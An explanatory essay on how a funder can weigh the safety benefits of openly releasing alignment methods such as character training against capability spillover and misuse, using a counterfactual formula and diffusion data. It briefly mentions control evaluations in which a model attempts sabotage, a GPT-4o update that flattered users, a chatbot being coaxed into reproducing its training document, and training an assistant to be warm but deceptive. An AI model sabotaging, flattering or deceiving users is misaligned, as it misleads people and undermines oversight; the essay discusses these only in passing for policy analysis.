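# How a funder can estimate the net value of openly releasing alignment work

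## What a funder decides when it pays for open alignment work

Alignment methods are techniques, with their code and data, for making an AI system behave as its developers or users intend. AI companies invent many of these methods for their own products. They publish some in full, outline others and keep the rest private. Outside researchers can try to rebuild a private method and publish the result, and a philanthropic foundation can pay them to do it.

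Suppose a university group asks a foundation to fund a public, documented version of character training, which gives a chatbot stable traits, values and manner. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, already use it. According to *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), they do not disclose the full details. That paper provides a first open implementation for three small models. The university group wants to do the same for much larger ones, with instructions that outsiders could follow. The foundation's staff think this would help safety research, but they also see that any chatbot company could download the work and use it to sell a more likable product.

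### How a model gets its behavior

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, computes its answers with billions of numbers called weights, which developers adjust during training. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model has wide knowledge but is a poor assistant, and may continue a question instead of answering it. Post-training is everything developers do to the weights afterwards, and it includes much alignment work. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models and do their own post-training on them. Without open-weight models, an open recipe for character training would have few users.

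The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model's weights so that it tends to give answers the second model scores highly.

Character training aims to give a model a consistent personality across conversations. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, builds it on a technique called Constitutional AI. The model critiques and revises its own responses during training using written principles, so the company does not rely solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has published the principles as *Claude's Constitution* and named the kinds of training data that Claude produces from them: conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings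 of possible responses. To repeat the training, an outsider would also need the prompts, the amounts of data, the order of the steps and the settings. The university group's grant would pay for working those out.

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to give similar ones. This can be one step in a published recipe, but it also lets a company imitate some of the polish of a rival's model without knowing how the rival trained it. Some effects of a private method may therefore spread even if nobody publishes the method.

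### Spillover and diffusion

Maiya and colleagues describe labs using character training both to make the assistant more engaging and to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Safety and product quality often overlap in this way. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company wants models to exercise good judgment in a wide range of novel situations. Good judgment is a safety goal because nobody can write a rule for every case, and business customers also want it before they hand a model a long task. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who founded the safety nonprofit LawZero, said that "safety is itself a core capability" in a statement quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

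The overlap is smaller for some methods than for others. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants seeking technical safety grants, includes control evaluations as a research area. In these evaluations, one team makes a model attempt sabotage while another tries to catch it or limit the damage. A good result may give a company more confidence in deploying a model, but it does not improve the model's answers. Character training is among the methods with the most overlap, because users notice the change in every conversation.

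Spillover is the capability or commercial gain that a released alignment method gives to AI developers. For example, a company might apply the published method to its companion app and gain subscribers. Spillover counts against release if the funder believes that faster or better-funded AI development leaves less time to make powerful systems safe. A funder who rejects that view would give spillover little or no weight. RLHF is the standard example, and researchers still dispute whether its contribution to safety justified the commercial boost it gave.

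Diffusion is the spread of an alignment method to people who lacked it and use it for safety, and it counts as a benefit. For example, a doctoral student might use the same recipe to train a model to be honest, then measure how long the honesty lasts when users try to argue the model out of it. One download can have both effects, as when a startup makes its app more charming and also stops it from flattering users in distress.

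### Five groups that could use a release

Who picks up the method largely determines the balance between spillover and diffusion. Five groups matter most.

- Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have the staff and computing power to try almost anything that outsiders publish. A lab that already has a better private version gains little. A lab without one could improve its product, its safety, or both, and any lab might borrow a useful detail.
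- Capable open developers release the weights of near-frontier models. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are examples. They could build the method into their next model, and everyone who downloads that model would then get the effects without having to understand the method. This makes them important for diffusion, but they also compete with the frontier labs, so the same adoption can add to spillover.
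- Small developers are companies, universities and hobby groups that adapt existing models and do not train near-frontier ones. A firm that makes a tutoring assistant could use the recipe to keep it patient and truthful with children. Many small developers would need working code and clear instructions, because they cannot afford weeks of trial and error.
- Safety researchers could take the method apart. They could test when it fails, compare it with cheaper alternatives, or train models with known bad traits and check whether auditors can find them. They need details that a product team might ignore, such as training data and intermediate versions of the model.
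- People who would misuse the method include fraudsters and propagandists. A procedure that makes an assistant reliably warm and honest can, with different written principles, make one that is reliably warm and deceptive.

One person or organization can fill several of these roles. A university laboratory, for example, may study a model for safety and also adapt it for a paying partner. The groups also differ in absorption capacity, meaning their ability to understand and use a released method. If a release is a paper without code, the frontier labs may be almost the only ones able to use it.

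### Who pays for such work, and what they ask

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Schmidt Sciences accepted proposals until May 2026 for grants of up to $1 million, with a higher tier of $1 million to $5 million or more.

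The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads a coalition called the Alignment Project, whose partners include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Its grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The fund began at £15 million and now exceeds £27 million, including $7.5 million that OpenAI pledged in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The fund is closed to applications, and UK AISI says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

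Other funders make smaller grants. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that will mostly make grants below $150,000. The Foresight Institute typically offers $30,000 to $100,000 through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. Governments also fund whole organizations. Canada and Germany committed C$300 million to LawZero in September 2026, as BetaKit reported.

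A funder deciding on the character-training proposal would want to know whether the applicants will publish the method and how publication would affect AI capabilities. These programs rarely ask applicants to address either question in writing.

| Funder | Openness | Effects on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | No general requirement; one area invites replication of an experiment on open-weight models | No general test; one area requires work beyond what companies already have an incentive to do |
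| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Not among the six key considerations | Not among them; applicants need a plausible argument that the work reduces risk from frontier AI |
| UK AISI, 2025 | Applicants should outline how they will disseminate or apply findings | Not among the five criteria; applicants should consider industry or regulatory needs |
| EA Funds, 2026 | The fund lists its grants publicly by default, with exceptions for privacy; no stated rule for results | No stated test |
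| Foresight Institute, 2026 | A stated aim is that AI-driven progress "remains open" | Reviewers judge how far a project reduces existential risk from AI |

Program officers may well raise both matters in interviews, but an applicant could meet most of these written criteria without considering who else would use the work.

Two rules in Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants steer money away from work that companies would do anyway, but neither addresses what companies gain from the work that grantees publish. The first covers externalized reasoning, the attempt to make models do more of their thinking in readable text, and requires applicants to go further than commercial researchers would. The second covers jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules. Open Philanthropy wanted studies of models that competently pursue a forbidden goal, because it expected simple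 blunders to become rarer as companies made their models more capable. The guide also welcomes research on drawing out a model's full abilities for testing. It notes that strong versions of this research could make models more capable, but sets no condition about that side effect.

Coefficient Giving's technical team also assesses possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a description of a research placement with the team. Neglectedness covers part of the problem, since a method that nobody outside the labs is rebuilding is neglected in the ordinary sense. But every large developer could still have its own private copy of that method.

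OpenAI argues that frontier labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and heavy computing, and that independent teams should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas outside any one company's plans. Building an open version of a method the labs already use fits neither role well, so it may go unfunded for reasons unrelated to its value.

Funders may soon have much more money to allocate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that in September 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Berger presented the figure as the output of a model, not a commitment, and it depended on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock-market listings. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on the labs' own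 valuations. This dependence also complicates decisions about release, because a foundation that holds AI shares could profit from spillover that it ought to count against release.

### Why "is this safety work?" does not settle the choice

A funder could ask only whether a proposal is safety work, without estimating the net value of releasing it. This is a reasonable first screen because the question is quick to answer, reviewers will often agree on it, and applicants have little room to argue from guesses about what rivals would do. Its weakness is that a proposal still counts as safety work even if the effects of releasing it change.

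Suppose every frontier lab and capable open developer already has a character-training method as good as the one in the proposal. Publishing the proposed method would then change little for them and would mainly affect researchers and small developers who would otherwise go without. Now suppose only one lab has such a method, and several near-frontier competitors have tried to match its product and failed. Publication would give those competitors the method they lacked. The code, researchers and safety rationale are the same in both cases, so a reviewer who checks only for safety relevance would approve both.

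A grant can also lose most of its value if someone else soon publishes the same material. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, which Anthropic had used in training. Amanda Askell of Anthropic quickly confirmed that the document was real, and in January 2026 the company published the full constitution under a license that lets anyone reuse it (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). A foundation that had paid someone that winter to reconstruct the text would have funded work that counted as safety work, but it would have bought a few weeks of earlier access at best.

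It is more useful to ask what the release changes, and for whom. This requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the release. The lab might have published the method itself, an insider might have leaked it, another group might have found it independently, or developers might have copied enough of its effects by distillation. For the character-training proposal, Anthropic's constitution is already published, and there is already open code that works on small models. The foundation should credit the grant only with what a version for larger models would add to these, and count against it only the help that developers and people with bad intentions could not have found elsewhere.

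## Setting up the estimate actor by actor

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defines an agent's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with the agent minus the value of the world without it. In the case of the character-training grant, many developers will eventually find some way to give a large model a stable character, with or without the release. The release lets some of them do so sooner and makes no difference to others. A funder can therefore estimate how much sooner each group of developers would use the method and whether that use would help or harm, then add up the results.

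### The formula

The net value V of a release is

V = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) × aᵢ × Mᵢ × (sᵢ − cᵢ) − G

where the sum runs over the groups i, and G is the cost of the grant. Each group has five inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example question for the character-training grant |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the group already has the method, or an adequate substitute, on the day of release | Does this open developer already train its models' character as well as the recipe would? |
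| a | Chance that the group can and will use the release | Would a tutoring firm with two engineers get the code to run, and would it bother? |
| M | Months by which the release brings the group's use forward | When would the firm otherwise have had something as good? |
| s | Safety value of one month's use | How much does a month of more truthful tutoring, or of extra research, reduce risk? |
| c | Capability or misuse cost of one month's use | How much does a month of better products speed up AI development, and how much fraud comes with it? |

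A group such as small developers may contain thousands of organizations. For that group, p is the share that already has the method, a is the share of the rest that would use it, and s and c are the monthly effects if the whole group used it.

The inputs s, c and G need a common unit. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, faces the same problem when it compares saving lives with raising incomes. In the discussion under GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024), a staff member says that GiveWell assigns 116 units of value to preventing a young child's death from malaria and 1.44 units to roughly doubling one person's income for a year. AI safety has no accepted exchange rates like these. A foundation can instead use dollars, by estimating what it would pay for a month of each group's safety work and what it would pay to avoid a month of each group's harm.

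Suppose a hypothetical group has a 25% chance of already having the method. If it doesn't, it has a 40% chance of using the release, which would come eight months before any substitute. Each month of use is worth $30,000 for safety and costs $10,000 in spillover, for a net value of $20,000. The group's expected contribution is therefore 0.75 × 0.4 × 8 × $20,000, or $48,000. If the safety value were $10,000 and the spillover cost $30,000, the same release would lose $48,000.

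The factors in front of the bracket are never negative, so they affect only the size of a group's contribution, and the bracket determines its sign. Because s and c are the hardest inputs to estimate and depend on contested views about AI risk, a funder can start by looking for groups whose p is close to one, or whose a or M is close to zero. Most of those groups will barely affect the total, whatever a month of their use is worth. Frontier labs may be an exception, since a small chance of speeding them up could still matter a great deal.

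### When another funder would have paid

The sum is correct only if the release depends on this grant. If another foundation would have funded the same work with probability f, the funder should multiply the whole sum by 1 − f. For example, if a release would do $400,000 of net harm and there is a 50% chance that someone else would fund it, declining the grant prevents only $200,000 of expected harm. The same chance would halve the credit for funding a good release.

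The other foundation would also have money left over for something else, so the estimate should include the value of that spending multiplied by f. GiveWell makes both adjustments for a program that gives children preventive malaria drugs. It put the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and at 65% in Togo. Largely for this reason, GiveWell rated the program about 30 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Sokoto but only about 11 times in Togo. It valued the other use that the Global Fund, one of the two funders, would make of the displaced money at about 14% of the value of the malaria program.

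When a reader asked where a figure like 20% came from, a GiveWell staff member replied that these estimates are "necessarily subjective guesses." GiveWell publishes ranges beside them and has occasionally checked how often programs it turned down found money elsewhere. An alignment funder could record its own estimates and ranges and make similar checks.

For alignment work, f is probably rising. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of public figures and best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding at $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Over the same period, funding from Longview Philanthropy rises from $60 million to $350 million, and funding from the OpenAI Foundation rises from nothing to $250 million. But f will still be low for many individual proposals, because a few organizations hold most of the money. Coefficient Giving and Macroscopic,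 a Swiss nonprofit, find most of their grants through their own research, and Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals it receives. If one foundation turns down a university group, there may be no other funder considering its work.

Sempere objects to the subtraction because it can give odd results when several funders are interested. If two foundations would each have paid in the other's absence, each can calculate that its grant changed nothing, although the release needed at least one of them. Sempere prefers Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. Here it would give each foundation half the credit. This helps foundations that plan together or want to divide credit and blame afterwards. For a foundation deciding alone whether to pay, a guess at f answers the question more directly.

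### Able to use a method but not to find it

The inputs p and a follow a framework that is older than most current alignment methods. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. OpenAI had recently held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator. In the debate over that decision, both the company and its critics drew on ideas from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them.

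Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with software flaws made publication look too safe. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the update to everyone automatically. No one can fix people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the phone that way, and criminals had already exploited that habit with artificial speech. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

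Counterfactual possession is their term for getting the knowledge without the publication. A would-be attacker might discover it independently or learn it from other attackers. The attacker could also learn it from another research group's publication, but they leave that route out of the decision because they want researchers to ask what the whole field should do.

In their account, absorption capacity depends on whether attackers read and understand research, how much money and further knowledge they would need to use it, and how easily defensive knowledge turns into an attack. For instance, a detector of machine-written text can help someone train a generator that evades it.

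The same two considerations apply to defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication protects people only if somebody works on a solution, a good solution exists, and it can spread without too much expense or effort. These added considerations belong in s in the formula. For example, a published method for making chatbots honest has little safety value if the firms that use it care only about making their products appealing.

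The actors who gain most from a publication are those in the middle of the range, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone." The product (1 − p) × a expresses this pattern. For example, a frontier lab that could certainly use a method but has a 90% chance of already having it would have a product of 0.1. A hobbyist who lacks the method but would struggle to use it (p = 0, a = 0.1) would also have a product of 0.1. A mid-sized developer with a p of 0.3 and an a of 0.7 would have a product of 0.49.

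The edges of the zone depend on how hard the knowledge is to produce and to apply. In the "Einstein case," only a few of the world's top scientists could have produced it, so the zone extends almost to the top of the range and even very capable groups gain. In the "script kiddie" case, named after amateurs who run attack programs they do not understand, the zone extends downwards because almost anybody can apply the knowledge.

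One publication can contain several kinds of knowledge, each useful to different actors. A strong insight is most useful to capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less capable groups most, because experts could rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training. If the university group adds working code and clear instructions, the hobbyist's a might rise from 0.1 to 0.5, while the lab's product would stay at 0.1.

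Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it. They set aside economic growth and other benefits of open science, so their framework covers only part of what a funder has to weigh. In an appendix, they suggest that it might also apply to people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of its risks, which is close to spillover. They also warn against looking only at the most capable wrongdoers. A small-time fraudster might need the publication even if a state's propaganda department doesn't, so the estimate should count each separately.

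### How long each group would have waited

Counterfactual possession also changes over time, since a developer that lacks the method today may have it by next spring even if the funder doesn't release it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses Shevlane and Dafoe's idea mathematically. The paper concerns the release of model weights that are useful for both attack and defense, but its reasoning also applies to methods.

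Without a release, each actor in Commey's model waits a random time until it can use an adequate substitute. Adequacy depends on the actor's purpose. A model may be good enough to find software flaws but not to get repairs installed. A distilled imitation of a rival's chatbot might satisfy the maker of a companion app, but not a researcher who needs to know what was in the training data.

The time an actor waits for a substitute is exponentially distributed with rate λ. An actor that still lacks a substitute therefore has the same chance of getting one in the next month, however long it has waited. The average wait is 1/λ, and the chance of still waiting at time t is e^(−λt).

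Rates for independent routes add up. A developer might take an average of 18 months to rediscover the method, 36 months to obtain it through a leak, or 12 months to distill something equivalent. The monthly rates of 1/18, 1/36 and 1/12 total 1/6, so the average wait for whichever comes first is six months.

A release gives an actor the capability immediately. If q is the usefulness of the released capability to that actor, the release adds q × e^(−λt) to the actor's expected capability at time t, where e^(−λt) is the chance that the actor would still have lacked the released capability without the release.

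Commey argues from this result that withholding can backfire. Well-resourced adversaries may quickly find substitutes while scattered defenders go without, in which case a release helps the defenders more. But Commey also works through cases where a release helps the adversaries more.

In one of them, the capability is equally useful to both sides, with q equal to 1, and the horizon is one year. The adversary's rate is 0.2 a year, an average wait of five years, and the defender's is 1.5 a year, an average wait of eight months. The chance of still lacking a substitute after a year is e^(−0.2), or 0.819, for the adversary and e^(−1.5), or 0.223, for the defender. The release therefore adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversary as to the defender, who would probably have had the capability soon anyway. An alignment release could have this result if safety researchers were close to rebuilding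 a method and fraudsters were far from it.

A release can also add more to the adversary than to the defender even when the adversary would find substitutes faster, if the capability is useful enough to the adversary. If the adversary finds substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and the defender at 0.5, but the capability is five times as useful to the adversary, then after a year the release has added 5e^(−2), or 0.677, to the adversary and e^(−0.5), or 0.607, to the defender. From about the thirteenth month the defender's gain is larger, because by then the adversary would very probably have found a substitute. Since the order depends on the date, a funder who uses this expression needs to fix a horizon before looking at the answer.

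Casual wrongdoers have a rate near zero because they would never look for a substitute, so a release gives them almost the full q. An adversary that already has a substitute gains nothing from the release. Withholding the work cannot take the capability away from that adversary, but it may still keep it from casual wrongdoers. Commey's remaining cases concern early access for selected defenders and default safeguards that skilled users can remove. Such safeguards can still be worthwhile if they deter enough casual misuse to outweigh the trouble they cause legitimate users.

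These gains measure capability. Before comparing them, Commey multiplies each by the good or harm the actor does with it. These multipliers are s and c in the formula for V.

### From waiting times to months gained

Commey's expression gives the gain at a single date. A funder needs the total over a period, because a researcher who gets the method in January can also use it in February and March. Adding up the chance of still waiting, from the release to a horizon H, gives the expected number of months gained:

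M = ∫₀ᴴ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λH)) / λ

Medical statisticians use the same quantity to compare treatments. *Restricted mean survival time* defines it as the average of the survival time or the horizon, whichever is shorter, and equates it with the area under the survival curve up to the horizon. A released method "survives" for as long as it has no substitute.

Choosing a 24-month horizon means guessing that after two years the method will be out of date or AI will have changed too much for the estimate to hold. The table shows how M depends on the average wait and the horizon.

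| Average wait without a release | Chance of still waiting after 24 months | Months gained, 12-month horizon | Months gained, 24-month horizon | Months gained, 36-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Under 0.1% | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 months | 7% | 6.6 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| 18 months | 26% | 8.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 |
| 24 months | 37% | 9.4 | 15.2 | 18.6 |
| Would never get one | 100% | 12 | 24 | 36 |

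With the 24-month horizon, average waits of 3, 9, 18 and 24 months give about 3, 8, 13 and 15 months gained. An error of a given size distorts M less when the wait is long. A funder who guesses 24 months when the truth is 18 overstates M by about two months, while guessing nine when the truth is three overstates it by more than five.

Commey discounts the future at a baseline rate of 0.35 a year, so that later months count for steadily less. This avoids a sudden cut-off at 24 months, which may seem arbitrary. The months gained are then 1/(λ + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate, or about 3, 7, 12 and 14 months for the same four waits. The choice between the two approaches matters much less than the estimate of the wait.

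Time in this estimate runs from the day of release, which may be long after the foundation signs the grant. If the project takes nine months and a group's average wait is also nine months, 63% of those who lacked the method at the start will have a substitute before the project ends. The funder should therefore estimate p for the expected release date. Groups also need time to get a release working, and Commey allows for this lag. With a lag of three months, the group with the nine-month wait gains 5.8 months instead of 8.4.

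GiveWell valued a grant by the time it would save, and later checked the result. In January 2022 it recommended $5 million for the nonprofit PATH to speed up the rollout of a malaria vaccine in parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, expecting vaccination to begin in January 2023 instead of January 2024. According to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), vaccination began in Malawi in November 2022, in Ghana in February 2023 and in Kenya in March 2023. GiveWell then asked Gavi, which finances vaccines in poorer countries, and the World Health Organization what would have happened without the grant. Both thought January 2024 was a reasonable estimate of the earliest start, although the WHO staff said late 2023 might have been possible. If January 2024 is right, the grant brought vaccination forward by 10 to 14 months.

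The check was easier because GiveWell had written down dates and milestones in advance. It regretted not speaking to anyone in the three countries before the grant or during the review. For an alignment release, the equivalent would be to ask small developers and researchers how soon they expect to have the method without help.

### What the exponential assumption leaves out

Real waiting times need not follow an exponential distribution. Software flaws that someone has found and kept secret are a rough comparison, because they too can come to light at any time. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports RAND Corporation data on more than 200 such flaws, which lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5 years. With an exponential distribution of the same average, those two figures would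 be about 2.0 and 9.6 years. The long waits fit closely, but there were more short ones than a constant rate would produce.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied how often separate parties discover the same flaw, using a dataset of more than 2,600 flaws. They found that rediscoveries were much more concentrated early on. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% came in the first month after the original disclosure. One likely reason is that several people were already examining the same code. Research groups also tend to work on the same problem at the same time.

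Using one constant rate overstates M when members of a group would wait very different lengths of time. Suppose half of a group would wait 3 months on average and the other half 33 months. The overall average is 18 months, which corresponds to about 13 months gained in the table. Calculating the halves separately gives 10 months. Splitting a mixed group is the simplest fix, and it is one reason to estimate actor by actor.

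The rate may also rise with time, for example if better open models and coding tools make a method easier to rebuild. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* gives the general version, in which the rate can vary over time and M is still the area under the survival curve. If a date is firm, the funder should use it directly. A group that is certain to wait 24 months gains 24 months from a release, while an exponential wait with the same average gives only 15.

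Commey also assumes that actors find substitutes independently. In practice, one leak or one company's decision to publish could supply everybody on the same day. Ignoring this possibility does not bias the expected value of V as long as each group's waiting time is right, because V is a sum over the groups. But such shared events make very good and very bad outcomes more likely, since the groups' gains would vanish or persist together.

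In the model, a developer either has access to the work or doesn't, but real substitutes are often partial. For developers who already use the open character-training code for small models, s and c should cover only the improvement over that code.

Actors in the model do not learn from one another or compete for scarce inputs either. A real release might prompt a rival to hurry its own version or lead a lab to share less of its next method, but a fixed λ does not account for these reactions.

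The biggest gap is in the evidence, because Commey's rates are illustrative assumptions and the paper lists six quantities that remain unmeasured. These include the time that sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders need to obtain an adequate substitute, and the harm from attackers who could act only after a free public release. Comparing the release dates of open and closed models does not fill this gap, because a model can be available long before a particular actor can use it.

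### A past case: GPT-3's training code

Estimates of this kind exist for one well-documented episode. OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3 in May 2020 without releasing the code or weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 series by Ben Cottier, covers nine similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, but an open model as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months.

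Cottier estimated how much sooner other developers would have finished if they had been able to use published training code.

| Developer | Time saved | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, for GPT-NeoX-20B | Two months | 90% range of one to six months |
| Meta, for OPT-175B | Two weeks | 90% range of one to six weeks |
| Top developers such as Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, if the code came out a year or more after the model | At most one month | 90% confidence in that limit |

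EleutherAI, an independent collective trying to replicate GPT-3, worked on the code for more than a year, with most members working far less than full time. Meta had more experienced staff, and its project log covers about 11 weeks. The top developers had private code that served the same purpose, so Cottier didn't expect a late publication to help them much.

All these figures are Cottier's judgments, based on project dates, conversations with people who had trained large models and personal intuition. Cottier was highly uncertain about them, and the upper end of the range for EleutherAI is six times the lower end. The order of the estimates is more believable than the exact numbers. It also fits the Goldilocks zone, since EleutherAI could use the code but needed a long time to write its own, and Cottier's best guess for it is about four times that for Meta.

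Even for EleutherAI, the code would have saved only a fraction of the project's time. Cottier thought the lack of a ready dataset had also delayed the group by four weeks, with a range of one to ten. OpenAI did publish GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that control training, and this probably saved EleutherAI about two weeks, with a range of zero to six. So M depends on which part of the work a release replaces. If small developers lack the computing power to run a character-training recipe, publishing it will bring their use of it forward by less time than they would otherwise have waited for the recipe.

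The leading labs seem to have gained more from the news of GPT-3 than they would have from its code. Cottier's best guess was that the news sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Frontier labs would get no comparable news from an open version of character training, because they already use the technique.

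## Whether frontier labs already have the method

For frontier labs, a funder first estimates p, the chance that a lab already has a recipe as good as the released one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have different staff and priorities, so the funder should estimate p separately for each.

### Knowing, building and using

A lab can know the idea behind a method without having a working version, and it can have a working version without using it in products. Every lab has had access to the idea of character training since 2024, when Anthropic announced that it had added it to Claude 3. Amanda Askell also outlined the procedure in an interview. In *Lecture 13* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert calls this "one of the only public descriptions of the process" and says the subject was largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

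Anyone who heard the interview would still have had to work out the details, and OpenAI had trouble doing so. In 2024 it began publishing its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. But in April 2025 it released a GPT-4o update, tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings, that made the model flatter people and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and the company withdrew the update within days. It knew what character it wanted but had no dependable way to produce it and check the result.

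In the formula, p refers to labs having a working version of the method or an adequate substitute. Use in products matters mainly as evidence that a lab has a working version, since it can't sell the results of a method that doesn't work yet. If a lab has a good version but keeps it out of its products, perhaps because the method makes the model worse at coding, the lab would still learn little from the release.

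### How fast secrets reach rivals

If a lab has never described a method in public, a funder can start from a base rate for how quickly technological information leaks. The economist Edwin Mansfield published data on this from 100 American firms in 1985. Rivals generally learned the detailed nature and workings of a new product or process within about a year, and learned of a firm's decision to develop one within about 12 to 18 months of that decision.

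If the average wait is a year and the leak rate is constant, a rival has a 78% chance of knowing the details 18 months after the first firm secretly learned them. But a rival needs more than the details to have a working version. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2004) used citations to measure how ideas spread through the American economy, and found that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after the second firm has done and published its own work, which probably explains part of the difference from Mansfield's figure. If the average wait were 4.8 years, the chance after 18 months would be only 27%.

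AI labs can move faster than either figure implies. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek rapidly followed with their own reasoning models, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025). Rivals could see from o1's performance that the approach worked, so they had a strong reason to hurry. They may not be able to see that a change in how a lab writes its training data has worked.

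Some secrets also last much longer than the average. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (Eric von Hippel, 1988) describes a small American steelmaker that kept a minor improvement in rolling steel secret for several years. It earned an extra $140 a ton because no similar mill could make a shape that some customers wanted. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting.

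Von Hippel also suggests that Mansfield's fast leaks may partly be deliberate exchanges between engineers at rival firms, who help one another and expect help in return. If AI researchers do the same, a lab whose staff have many friends at other labs will hear about a method sooner than an isolated lab. A funder should then give the isolated lab a lower p, even if its researchers are equally good.

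### What insiders know that outsiders do not

In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, in which Buck and Anders compare two ways for Buck to learn more about making AI go well. Buck could take a job at a frontier lab, with normal employee access, or have a crystal ball that shows everything Buck would otherwise know some number of months later. Buck's median guess is that the job would be as useful as a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead.

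Buck reached this figure by considering three kinds of inside knowledge: safety work, the abilities of unreleased models, and advances in algorithms and model design. The lab employees Buck asked gave a similar median answer, but nobody has done a proper survey. The guess applies to a well-connected researcher who often talks to lab staff and hears rumors. A doctoral student without such contacts would presumably learn much more from a job at a lab.

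Buck considers safety work the most important of the three kinds, because employees know much more about alignment training, the problems that arise in it and how the company handles them. Character training is the main example. Some lab employees told Buck that this knowledge had moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI, while others said it had not changed them much.

A lab with a small overall advantage can still have a long lead on one method. Suppose a lab has 20 equally useful secrets, of which 18 become public after one month and two after 16 months. The average wait is 2.5 months, but anyone who needs one of the last two waits more than a year. As real examples of long waits, Buck and Anders note that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months and finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing the model.

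Buck's figure of 2.5 months compares the value of one company's private knowledge with the value of early news from the entire field, so it isn't an average of waiting times. A lab's character-training recipe could stay private for three years and the two might still be equally useful, because hearing about everything else 2.5 months early is worth a lot. A funder should therefore not enter 2.5 months as the wait for a particular method.

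The post makes another observation that is more useful for estimating p. As far as Buck and Anders know, frontier labs have relatively few secrets in common that outsiders lack, and what an employee knows beyond outsiders is mostly about their own company. If this is right, the labs may have several different private recipes for character training, some better than others, and proof that Anthropic has a good one would be only weak evidence that xAI does.

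### Finding out what a particular lab has

A funder can gather several kinds of evidence about a lab, most of it in a few days. The funder can start with system cards, which labs publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | How the released model did on the lab's own tests | The lab chooses the tests, and a good score may have several causes |
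| Papers and company posts | That the lab knew the idea by a certain date | The lab may have dropped the method since, or replaced it with a better one it hasn't described |
| Constitutions and model specifications | What behavior the lab wants | The lab may put little effort into training for it |
| Job postings | What the lab plans to build or expand | A lab may recruit because it lacks a method or because it already relies on one |
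| Former staff | Whether a working version existed when they left | Their knowledge goes out of date, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can share |
| Current researchers | Whether the release would interest their team | They may not know what other teams have, and they may hold back what matters most |
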